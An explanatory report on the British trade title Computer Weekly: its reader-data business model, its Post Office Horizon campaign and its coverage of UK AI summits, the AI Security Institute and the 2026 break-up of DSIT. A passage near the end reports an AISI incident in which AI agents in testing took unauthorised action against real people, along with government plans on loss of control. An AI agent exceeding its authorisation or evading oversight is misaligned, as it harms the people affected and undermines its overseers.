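# Computer Weekly and its reporting on AI policy in the United Kingdom

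## What is Computer Weekly, and who pays for it?

Computer Weekly is a British trade publication for people who buy and run information technology (IT) for companies and public bodies. It began as a newspaper in 1966 and has been digital-only since 2011, as a website and a weekly magazine. It is owned by Informa TechTarget. It is free to read, and most of its revenue comes from technology suppliers, who pay for information about its readers. It has always covered government, because government buys a great deal of IT, and that coverage now includes policy on artificial intelligence (AI).

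### From job advertisements to reader data

Iliffe Electrical Publications, a firm on London's South Bank, published the first issue of Computer Weekly on 22 September 1966. Chris Hipwell, the first managing editor, had been working on a quarterly called *Data Processing*. He saw that a weekly could cover stories the quarterly missed and carry recruitment advertising, on which employers were spending a lot. According to Computer Weekly's *CW@50*, the paper started with a controlled circulation of 10,000 computer professionals. In controlled circulation, a publisher gives copies to people whose jobs qualify them and charges advertisers to reach them.

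From the start, Computer Weekly used front-page leaders (articles giving the opinion of the publication or its editor) to press ministers to back the British computer industry against the Americans. In December 1966, one leader writer noted that the country now had a Ministry of Technology but was "still in the same state of muddle".

Advertising funded the paper for decades. At its peak, according to the journalism trade title Press Gazette, it ran 100 pages of classifieds a week and took £20m in advertising revenue. After 2001 the job advertisements moved to the web, and display advertising did not make up for the loss. Bryan Glick, who arrived as editor in 2009 from the rival title Computing, told Raywood (2025), in *Tech media challenges*, that he had found "an ailing print publication" and a website that got 90% of its income from display advertising.

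Reed Business Information, by then the owner, sold Computer Weekly to the technology media company TechTarget in April 2011. The last printed issue was due on 19 April, after almost 45 years in print, and Computer Weekly gave 26 April as the date of the takeover. It had a staff of ten. Ownership next changed in 2024, when TechTarget merged with Informa's technology business and Informa took a controlling 57% of the combined company.

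### How the model works

Visitors can read one article on the site before it asks them to register and give basic details about their work. The publisher combines these details with a log of what each reader opens, and it tracks reading of the magazine's PDF edition in the same way. An IT manager who opens many articles on data storage may well be about to buy some, which is useful information for companies that sell it.

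The publisher sells market information about which subjects are drawing interest, and from what sort of reader. It also does lead generation, which means selling technology suppliers information about readers who may become their customers. "We are basically a data analytics business," Glick told Ponsford (2016), in *The great escape*. At the time, display advertising brought in less than 30% of the title's income. The model was much the same ten years later, when Brooker (2026), in *Computer Weekly has bucked trend of tech journalism decline growing editorial team*, described a business that did not rely on paid subscriptions or on programmatic advertising, which software places automatically.

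On its page for marketers, *The leading source of UK tech news and analysis*, Informa TechTarget offers sponsors British leads chosen by the topics a reader has followed over the previous three months. Sponsors can target any of more than 100 topic sections individually, including AI and data centres. The company says it generates 76,500 leads a quarter, but that figure covers a whole portfolio of British sites, including MicroScope and Accountancy Age.

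Computer Weekly has a conflict of interest because the companies that buy its leads are also the companies its journalists write about. A supplier that dislikes a story can take its budget elsewhere, as display advertisers always could. Even if no supplier complains, an article earns most when it attracts a reader whose interest a supplier will pay for, so a guide to choosing a cloud contract is probably worth more to the sales team than a report on a select committee hearing, however good the report. These incentives are not evidence that anybody has given in to them.

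Glick argues that the model helps journalism. He told Raywood that it leads to "an editorial focus on depth and context, unique content and investigations". The reasoning is that a registered reader is worth far more than a passing click, and people register for things they cannot get elsewhere. Pack's *How a print publication prospered by switching to online* quotes an earlier article in which Computer Weekly made the same case and described itself as "freed from the tyranny of chasing any hit on the website".

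This is a convincing answer to the charge of clickbait, but it does not deal with the suppliers, since a deep and exclusive article can still be gentle on them. Glick did not address that point when he defended the model in his interviews with Press Gazette. His employer also uses his reputation to sell. The same page for marketers invites them to hear him explain how publishers earn trust and how that trust "drives real commercial results". A better test is the paper's long record of reporting on large suppliers and their customers.

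### Audience and staff

Brooker reported in September 2026 that the editorial team had grown from 18 to 30 full-time journalists in ten years, while most technology titles were making cuts. Informa TechTarget itself made cuts in 2025. Glick told McPhee (2026), in *What I've learned*, that his team writes in five languages from seven countries, so not all 30 can be covering Britain.

The publisher gives conflicting subscriber figures for the weekly digital magazine. Computer Weekly's *About Us* lists 200,000 subscribers, while TechTarget's *The leading source of UK IT news and analysis*, a page for advertisers, lists 55,000.

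| Figure | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 magazine subscribers | TechTarget's page for advertisers; Brooker gives the same number | The United Kingdom |
| 200,000 magazine subscribers | Computer Weekly's own "About Us" page | No territory or date given |
| 270,000 registered users | Glick, to Brooker | Everyone registered, a wider group than magazine subscribers |
| About 300,000 website visits a month | Similarweb, an outside estimate that Brooker cites | The website |

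The two subscriber numbers are consistent if the larger one counts readers in every country. The larger number may also be out of date, because Ponsford gave a weekly distribution of 200,000 in 2016, or as many as 400,000 including the regional editions for places such as the Nordic countries and South East Asia. 55,000 is the safer estimate of the readership for a story about British policy.

Traffic appears to have fallen since 2016, when Ponsford put it at around a million visitors a month. The comparison is rough because Similarweb's figure is an outside estimate of visits, not visitors. A fall would fit with Glick's complaint to McPhee that Google "is killing quality journalism" by deciding on a whim which sites searchers see. Glick added that readers who arrive through AI search tools are more engaged than casual browsers. Losing casual visitors does less harm to a business that sells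 data on registered readers than to a site that depends on advertising, though it still leaves fewer people who might register.

### The campaigns, and Horizon above all

Outside its trade, Computer Weekly is best known for a few very long investigations. Tony Collins, its executive editor from 1989 to 2010, pursued the first. In 1994 a Chinook helicopter crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, and the official verdict was that the two dead pilots had been grossly negligent. Collins kept investigating both the helicopter's engine-control software and whether the Royal Air Force had followed its own rules in blaming the men. Arbuthnot recalled in *CW@60* that he had taken the Ministry of Defence's line as a defence minister until Collins persuaded him otherwise. The campaign to clear the pilots succeeded after 16 years. The paper also campaigned over the cost of the National Health Service's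 computer programme.

It was Collins, too, who put a reporter named Rebecca Thomson on to the Post Office.

Sub-postmasters run local post office branches under contract. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu developed to replace paper records. GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes it as Europe's biggest non-military IT project of its time. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon showed how much money the branch should have. Faults in the software could make that figure wrong, so that a branch appeared to have lost money it had never had. The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by carelessness or error, and the Post Office trusted Horizon's figures over the sub-postmasters' word. Sub-postmasters could pay the shortfall from their savings, sign accounts they knew to be wrong and risk a charge of false accounting,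 or refuse and risk losing the branch. Between 2000 and 2015 the courts convicted about 770 people on the basis of Horizon data, according to a count that Computer Weekly gave before Parliament intervened.

Alan Bates, who had lost his Post Office branch in north Wales after refusing to make up shortfalls, wrote to the paper in 2004, when he was the only person making the complaint. Lee Castleton, another former sub-postmaster, contacted it in 2008 with a very similar story, and the paper looked for more cases. In May 2009 it published Thomson's *Bankruptcy, prosecution and disrupted livelihoods*, which described seven cases after what she called a six-month investigation. Castleton had fought a £27,000 shortfall in court, lost, and gone bankrupt. Jo Hamilton had called the helpdesk about a £2,000 deficit and followed the instructions, and three minutes later the deficit was £4,000. Noel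 Thomas had spent his sixtieth birthday in prison.

Thomson wrote that none of the seven had firm evidence that the IT was at fault. She printed the Post Office's denial ("There is no evidence that points to any fault with the technology") and the opinion of a fraud investigator who thought that a real flaw would have shown up in all 14,000 branches. But she also reported that this investigator had not been able to examine the terminal in question, and she had found a letter in which the Post Office told an MP that branches "may experience very occasional failures". Two independent IT specialists gave their views, and one said that almost every system ever built has malfunctioned at some point. The article established a pattern of similar complaints and an official position that anyone who knew computers would find hard to believe, but it did not prove that Horizon was broken.

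Almost nobody followed up the story. The paper's own account, Magnetic's *Computer Weekly reporting on the Post Office scandal* (2024), attributes this to the Post Office telling other journalists that the story was rubbish. Private Eye and the BBC's Panorama covered it later. Karl Flinders, now chief reporter, took over the subject in 2010. By his own count in *CW@60*, he has since written almost 700 articles on it, about 300 of them before most of the country had heard of the affair. Many reported a single small development, such as a hearing, a letter or another case.

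Bates formed a campaign group after the 2009 article and led hundreds of sub-postmasters into the High Court. In 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that Horizon was not robust and could cause unexplained losses. Computer Weekly's *Subpostmasters in Court of Appeal to end 20 year torment* reports that he also found the Post Office had engaged in "oppressive behaviour" when demanding money. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed a first large group of convictions, and a public inquiry followed. In January 2024 ITV broadcast a drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, and by May Parliament had passed a law quashing the remaining convictions in one go.

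Computer Weekly says its reporting "heavily" informed the High Court case, but it is not a neutral judge of its own influence. Outside evidence supports a more modest claim. Arbuthnot, who took up Hamilton's case as an MP, wrote that Collins's involvement alone convinced him the story was worth pursuing. The public inquiry lists Thomson's article, dated 11 May 2009, as evidence in connection with more than two dozen witnesses, including Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive. Glick himself called the drama "the final catalyst" when he spoke to Maher (2025), in *Computer Weekly editor to national media*, but added that its producers could not have made it without the earlier journalism.

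The investigation offers partial evidence on whether suppliers influence the paper. Its main target was the Post Office, which buys technology and would have little use for sales leads. But Fujitsu sells technology, and long after the paper moved to selling reader data, it kept reporting critically on Fujitsu's part in the affair and on the money Fujitsu was still earning from Horizon. So the business model did not prevent 15 years of hostile coverage of a big supplier's product. One celebrated campaign cannot show whether the model affects the choice of everyday stories.

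Recognition came late, when Computer Weekly won Campaign of the Year at the 2024 British Journalism Awards. Thomson received an OBE (a state honour) for services to justice in the New Year honours that followed. The Association of Online Publishers named Flinders its Journalist of the Year. The British Society of Magazine Editors gave Glick its top award in 2024, and its business-to-business editor's prize in 2025 for the second year running.

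### AI policy dates, 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took charge of AI policy, in February 2023. In November 2023 the government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that month to test such models. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Labour won the July 2024 general election under Keir Starmer. In January 2025 his government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which proposed AI Growth Zones, areas the government designates for faster building of AI data centres. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and his government broke up DSIT the same month.

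## How has it reported the AI summits and the AI Security Institute?

Computer Weekly has written at length about each of the four global AI summits that governments have held since 2023. Its reporters sought comment from a wide range of sources, mostly outside government. Their coverage of the AI Security Institute's renaming was much less informative because they relied on a press release.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

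Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park calling for AI to be safe, trustworthy and centred on people. Most of the praise in Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* came from people who had a part in the event or an interest in its success. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative on AI, called it "remarkable" to have achieved so much in ten weeks. Tino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and chaired a roundtable, pointed to a new American safety institute and to enthusiasm for an international panel of scientists. Russ Shaw of London Tech Advocates, who had not attended, thought the summit would reflect well on British technology firms. Julian David of the trade association TechUK was glad to have China and the US in one discussion, but he warned against "a showpiece every six months".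 Reporters could not enter the roundtables, so the paper relied on the chairs' accounts of them.

Computer Weekly also reported an open letter in which more than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations called the summit a "missed opportunity". They said it focused on speculative future risks, excluded workers and let big technology firms dominate. Individual signatories included a former chair of the government's own AI Council and a Cambridge professor of machine learning, so the letter was harder to dismiss as the work of professional campaigners.

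The article's treatment of catastrophic risk is lopsided. Ian Hogarth chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, the £100m government team that became AISI. He told the summit that some experts feared "catastrophic consequences" from uncontrolled advances, that he worried about progress outrunning society's ability to protect itself, and that nobody in the room knew whether more computing power would produce new harms. Computer Weekly gave him two paragraphs and gave nine, four of them on extinction, to Abeba Birhane, an adviser on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation. She spoke at a different event the day before, so they were not responding to each other.

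Birhane argued that the extinction scenario had no scientific basis and suited the companies building AI, because talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the "real, actual, concrete harms" for which people could hold them responsible now. She then turned to those harms, describing language models as "stochastic parrots" that produce likely-looking text without grasping what it means, and citing a model that wrote a scientific paper on the health benefits of eating crushed glass. Her own audits had found more hateful content when developers used bigger datasets, which contradicts the common assumption that good and bad material cancel out at scale.

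The audits were good evidence about the models that existed then, but they could not show whether later models would be dangerous in other ways. Companies can also exploit a fear that is well founded. Hogarth's side still seemed weaker, because readers learned that he was worried but not how a catastrophe might happen.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, described the range of views more fully in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued the case for existential risk before the summit, and Meta sent senior people to argue for optimism. Martin took a position between them, regarding disinformation, biased public services, cyber attacks and biological weapons as separate, manageable problems. Like Birhane, he feared that talk of extinction would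 divert effort, much as warnings of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" had once distracted governments from ordinary software flaws. But he thought even the wildest optimist would accept some monitoring of existential risk, so the real disagreement was over how to divide limited effort. Computer Weekly's review largely omits this middle position.

This debate took place in 2023. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could finish had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That August it disclosed that AI agents in its own tests had acted against real people. These findings make it hard to keep calling the danger "non-existent", as Birhane did, though neither makes extinction likely.

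The review mentions AISI only in brackets, as the British counterpart of the new American institute. Rishi Sunak had announced AISI a week before the summit, when few people could have guessed that it would matter more than the declaration.

### Seoul, May 2024

Computer Weekly interviewed six people for its *AI Seoul Summit review*. Three came from campaigning or research groups: Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI; Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data; and Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The other three, Jamie Moles of ExtraHop, Eleanor Lightbody of Luminance and Chris McClean of Avanade, worked for firms that sell technology or advice to businesses. Such firms might also want Computer Weekly's sales leads.

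Sixteen AI companies had made a voluntary promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The interviewees disagreed about whether a voluntary promise was enough. Davies compared AI with medicines, for which governments first set a high bar for approval and gave regulators the power to keep a product off the market, and detailed standards developed later. In a voluntary system, he said, "companies have all the leverage, because they can simply decide to walk away". Bello made the same comparison and said that nobody would ask a pharmaceutical laboratory to write its own rules. Both wanted something like the regulation of medicines, although Bello worked for a group concerned with catastrophe and Davies for one that studies AI's present effects on society.

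Moles took the opposite view. He criticised OpenAI for having just disbanded its team on long-term risks, which he called "a complete contradiction", but he trusted politicians even less. He wanted the heads of the AI companies to state publicly what they would do. McClean agreed that industry should not let governments lead the discussion. This is the most useful of Computer Weekly's summit articles because the people in it disagree about something specific and give their reasons.

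Cantwell-Corn said that technology companies fund much academic research on AI and control the computing power it needs. He argued that experts therefore reach safety institutes such as AISI with ideas already shaped by company interests, even if nobody puts pressure on them afterwards. Davies added that civil society had little presence on the institutes' boards. The article contains no reply from AISI.

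Both men did welcome one AISI announcement, an £8.5m grant programme for "systemic AI safety", meaning the effects of AI on society as a whole. Cantwell-Corn hoped it would lead to research on jobs, public services and the market power of large firms. Nine months later the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and described its work more narrowly.

### Paris, February 2025

At the Paris summit, 61 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. It covered access for poorer countries, market concentration, the environment and work. Britain and the US refused to sign. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* makes the American position clear by quoting a speech in which JD Vance, the vice-president, said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". On the British position, it has only a line from Keir Starmer's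 spokesperson about signing initiatives "in UK national interests". Its rival Computing had slightly more that week in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, which includes the government's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity".

Six people from outside government commented. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal risked Britain's credibility on trustworthy AI. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data wondered whether ministers objected to anything in the text or were "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticised the idea behind Vance's speech. She said regulation makes AI less biased and easier to explain, and that people sacked by an opaque system gain nothing from a lack of regulation. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for IT, was milder,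 citing a survey in which 88% of technology experts wanted Britain to lead on ethical standards, "whether that's through a declaration or not".

Unlike Full Fact, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, criticised the statement itself, which Britain had turned down. She said it offered no means of holding companies to account and failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits.

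Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, thought the signatures were a side issue. He had attended many events that ended in "statements and handshakes and warm words", and he judged a summit by the institutions and money it left behind. Paris had produced a coalition on sustainable AI and Current AI, a foundation to support AI in the public interest. His is the only real dissent in the article, and it is a strong one because the statement was not binding. Computer Weekly quoted nobody outside politics who defended the refusal on its merits, and no specialist in catastrophic risk, although it observed that the summit had turned from safety towards investment and cutting red tape.

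### The renaming, days later

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reports the main changes accurately. The institute would concentrate on security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, partly on ways to stop abusers using AI to make images of children. Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to explore uses of AI in public services.

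Kyle said, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," and Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. But the institute was dropping bias as a subject, so either it had never done much work on bias or Kyle was playing down a real change. Computer Weekly did not ask which was true, or what would become of the systemic safety grants it had reported on from Seoul.

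The article quotes only Kyle, Hogarth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and takes all their quotes from the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The paper reminded readers that Britain had just refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, but it also introduced an error. Officials had written that Britain would "look to secure" further agreements with AI companies as a step towards economic growth, a pillar of the government's programme. Computer Weekly wrote that Britain "will put in place" those agreements, and described the agreements, rather than growth, as the pillar.

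Computing was far more critical. Its reporter joked that the government's plans were "now unburdened by those pesky ethics", noticed that crime and security had already been part of the institute's remit, and pointed out that the Anthropic deal contained no firm commitments. But Computing also wrongly reported that the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI". SC UK, a cyber security title, emailed the government for comment and was told only that the institute's mandate was "crystal clear".

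The most useful criticism came from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of large technology companies. She accepted security as the goal but doubted that the new arrangements would deliver it. She argued that frontier models have weaknesses of their own and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them, so putting them into defence systems could make a country less safe. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear such systems too early, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships, one of which the government had announced in the same press release.

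Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. His own department would continue work on bias through a funding competition on fairness and through AI assurance, the checking of systems before and during use. He had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals misusing them. His warning about the models corrects Computing. It also adds to Computer Weekly's report, which listed weapons, hacking and crime but did not mention that the institute would also study loss of human control.

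### New Delhi, February 2026

By the fourth summit, safety was much lower on the agenda. Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit* describes a deliberate turn from existential risk towards economic development, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives the same interpretation. China, the US and Britain all backed the summit's non-binding declaration. Leading AI companies voluntarily committed to be open about how people use AI and to improve testing in neglected languages and cultures. On the summit's last day, the White House official Michael Kratsios said, "we totally reject global governance of AI".

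Computer Weekly focused mainly on open source AI, which others can inspect and adapt, and took most of its comments from two organisations that promote it. Amanda Brock runs OpenUK, the industry body for open technology. Raffi Krikorian and Linda Griffin work for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Griffin argued that a few firms' control of web browsers would entrench their power over AI. She may be right, but the article does not mention that Mozilla competes with those firms.

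Griffin's remark that the Bletchley summit had vilified open source as a security risk appears in almost the same words in *Behind the Velvet Rope*, Mozilla's post on New Delhi. Computer Weekly also made a similar claim in its own voice, though its 2023 review had not mentioned open source. Brock accused the Indian firm Sarvam AI of presenting proprietary models as open, and the article includes no reply from the company. Computing had Brock write its account of the summit, *On the ground at India’s AI Impact Summit*, under a byline that at least made her interest clear. In it, she described arriving to find OpenUK's signs at the airport.

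Computer Weekly's report includes no safety researchers. The closest is Simon Chesterman, a legal academic, whose earlier remarks it includes. He argued that countries agreed to control nuclear technology after seeing what it could do, but that AI's harms are scattered and may never produce a single crisis that forces governments to act.

Computer Weekly has also made careless mistakes. It once referred to "OpenAI's Brock" and called Narendra Modi India's president, though he is prime minister. Its Seoul review misspelled the Bletchley Declaration as the "Bletchley Deceleration". It reported that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, while the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives the total as 89 countries and the EU. Late signatures might explain the difference.

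### AISI's work in 2026

That spring Computer Weekly reported frontier AI mainly as a cyber threat. *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* covered an open letter in which the minister Liz Kendall warned companies that new models were getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had just unveiled one such model, Mythos. *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* opened with a call by Dan Jarvis, the security minister, for AI companies to help build national defences.

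In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident from late July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reported the incident in Infosecurity Magazine on 5 August. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed their design, and could resume most of its evaluations by 1 October.

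On 12 October the government announced a set of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The most concrete was an extension of two pilots in which AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. Much of the rest was still at the stage of study:

- Ministers would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, to protect services such as hospitals from AI risks. These included loss of control, which they defined as autonomous systems evading human oversight.
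- They would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.
- AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would examine how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers who could not adequately control the risks: "do not release the system".

At the end of November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out their concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence of this speeding up development, and that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair Commons committees, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI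 debate with Andy Burnham*. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham responded that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

A limited search found no Computer Weekly report on the incident in AISI's testing, the October measures or the letter. The paper may well have covered all three, so the lack of results is no basis for judging its coverage.

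### Present harms or catastrophe?

| Article | Named voices from outside government | Who raises catastrophic or long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Cuéllar, Shaw, David, Schaake, Birhane, Towers | Hogarth fears catastrophe, Cuéllar and Shaw welcome attention to longer-term risks, Birhane rejects talk of extinction |
| Seoul, 2024 | Bello, Moles, Lightbody, Cantwell-Corn, Davies, McClean | Bello wants every risk discussed, Moles criticises OpenAI for closing its team |
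| Paris, 2025 | Dudfield, Leon Smith, Tennison, Wachter, Marcus, Bracken | Nobody, though Marcus regrets the retreat from earlier safety commitments |
| Renaming, 2025 | Amodei | The government, on weapons and cyber attacks |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Brock, Krikorian, Griffin, Chesterman | Chesterman, who doubts that catastrophe will come first |

Computer Weekly's Bletchley coverage offers some evidence that the paper favours discussion of present harms. It gave Birhane nine paragraphs and Mary Towers of the Trades Union Congress a whole section on software that hires, directs and assesses workers. Nobody in the five articles explains step by step why a capable AI system might escape human control. The paper also adopted some of the critics' vocabulary in its own prose. The Seoul review quotes Bello as saying "we need all visions", but the division of risks into those "speculative or already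 occurring" comes from the reporter's paraphrase.

On the other hand, Sunak had built his summit around frontier risk and given Hogarth a platform, so a reporter looking for what the organisers had left out would naturally turn to unions and critics like Birhane. The institute's renaming is even harder to reconcile with the theory that Computer Weekly favours present harms. The government had told the institute to stop looking at bias, which would have given a paper with that preference an easy story and many critics to quote. Computer Weekly quoted none of them. In New Delhi, its sources cared mostly about market power, an issue that belongs to neither the frontier-risk nor the present-harms camp.

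Computer Weekly's coverage of the Bletchley summit was tilted, but its reporting does not follow a consistent line. Access to sources probably explains more of the coverage. Campaign groups, trade bodies and ministers' press offices all supply comment on the day, and Computer Weekly used what was available. Researchers who test frontier models are harder to reach, and their absence weakens both sides of the argument. None of the five articles explains how AISI tests a model, although they were written for people who work with computers.

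## How has it covered AI policy and the use of AI inside government?

Computer Weekly reports most AI policy announcements by summarising the official statement, and it sometimes gets the figures wrong. Its reporting is better on how Whitehall organises its technology and on AI systems already in use, for which campaign groups and public bodies have supplied the documents.

### The break-up of DSIT

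Andy Burnham scrapped DSIT on his first day as prime minister and gave few details of what would replace it. The Commons was in recess, so peers asked the first questions. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* covered the exchange on 22 July 2026. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, said the reorganisation would take 12 months, the span of three generations of frontier models. He asked for assurance that AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests public money in British AI companies, would keep their momentum.

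Computer Weekly printed an exchange between Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat, and Ruth Anderson, the minister. Dixon put Britain's spending on AI at roughly 0.3% of the £500bn that the leading global companies were spending that year, and asked whether the government would now specialise or keep trying to lead in everything. Anderson replied that economic growth was a priority, but did not say whether the government would specialise.

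The headline of City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* quotes another peer in the same debate. City AM also reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that the decision originated in the Cabinet Office. Computer Weekly did not report where the decision came from.

On 23 July Computer Weekly published its own reporting on an internal document showing where DSIT's teams would go, which the department confirmed. The paper's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* set out most of the moves below. The rest come from the Lords debate and later articles.

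| New home | What moved there |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | AI strategy, the use of AI across the civil service, AISI |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | The Government Digital Service (GDS), including the government's AI incubator; cyber security; digital identity, skills and infrastructure; online harms |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | UK Research and Innovation, the research agency ARIA, the UK Space Agency, the Met Office, the National Physical Laboratory, the Intellectual Property Office, the Sovereign AI Unit |

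The paper took two of its outside comments from LinkedIn. Tom Skinner, a former special adviser at DSIT, had written before the decision that scrapping the department would be "an act of national self-harm". Tom Hollywood of the advisory firm DGA Group thought the technology industry could only conclude that the government was giving it a lower priority. Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, welcomed the promotion of the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who would now attend cabinet, but feared that moving AI to the business department would disrupt work on regulation. The paper wrote "perhaps she is right", although it had just reported that AI strategy was going to the Cabinet Office, and it did not explain the mismatch. It said AI might now be on "a stronger footing" but left open whether the rest of digital government would recover.

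Six days later, in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* for Tech Policy Press, Ball (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion, judging AI policy to be the most fragmented area of all. He drew on Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of GDS, who had traced the AI incubator to DCMS, AI adoption and preparedness to the business department, and AISI to the centre. That makes Phillips's worry understandable. Ball doubted that Narayan would oversee much of this from day to day. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government similarly noted, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, that Narayan's responsibilities were split between two departments and that neither would house GDS.

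Ball and Dunlop differ a little over GDS, the team that builds online public services and sets standards for them. Ball attributed its early success to the Cabinet Office's power over reluctant departments, which DCMS lacks. Dunlop pointed out that GDS had struggled to change Whitehall even when it was in the Cabinet Office. Ball also quoted Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, who thought a quieter period might be welcome after six years of "absolute breathlessness". Computer Weekly lists the moves more fully than Ball does, but he better explains what they mean for AI.

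The third report, Computer Weekly's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*, followed on 24 July. Vallance, who had resigned as science minister days earlier, would chair a taskforce, led by Narayan, to carry out the government's AI strategy and spread AI through the public sector. Nearly all of this, along with the statements from Burnham and Vallance, came from that day's official release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Computer Weekly added some earlier remarks by Vallance about growth between Oxford and Cambridge.

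Computer Weekly didn't mention that Vallance answers directly to the prime minister, while the taskforce reports to Narayan and the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo. This was worth including after two days of reports about confused responsibilities. The paper also repeated the official claim that Vallance led the Vaccine Taskforce during the pandemic, but Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it in 2020, when Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser.

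### The June announcements

A month before DSIT ceased to exist, it made several AI announcements in the same week. Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* quotes two ministers, Rachel Reeves and Liz Kendall, and takes both quotes from the official release, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. The government presented the package as a partnership with trade unions, but the article quotes no union.

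The largest item was £100m for a scheme called Bridge AI. Officials said it would "match British companies with British AI", which means introducing businesses to suppliers. Computer Weekly called it "a £100m matching investment for British companies", which suggests the government would match what each company spent. An IT manager could have budgeted for a subsidy the government had not announced. Computer Weekly also wrote that £5m would go to the AI Growth Zones, but the release had promised £5m to each zone.

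Computer Weekly also did not ask how much of the £100m was new. The release described expanding the scheme "with £100m", but Kendall spoke of "expanding to £100m" in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, which suggests the total includes earlier funding.

More than 30 organisations had agreed to give the government data on how they used AI, to help it shape policy. Computer Weekly described them as "UK companies", but the official list includes Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, American firms that sell AI to many of the others and have an interest in the resulting policy. The paper did add detail on a prize for employers who use AI to help their workers, reporting that judges would shortlist 50 organisations and business school professors would write case studies of the top three.

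A second Computer Weekly report, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, covers a consortium that the government set up, under BCS, to make AI assurance a recognised profession. It says "the AI market" could contribute £18.8bn to the economy by 2035. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* gives that figure for AI assurance alone, which it says contributed £1.01bn in 2024.

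Even the correct figures deserved questioning, because growth from £1.01bn to £18.8bn is more than eighteenfold, yet Sue Daley of TechUK predicted in the same BCS statement that the market could grow sixfold over the next decade. Computer Weekly quoted only Narayan and the consortium's chair, Emma McGuigan, and left out that the government had convened the group for just one year. It did report the launch alongside other recent spending, including a £500m fund that buys stakes in young AI companies. Computer Weekly had reported the plan for the consortium the previous September but did not mention this.

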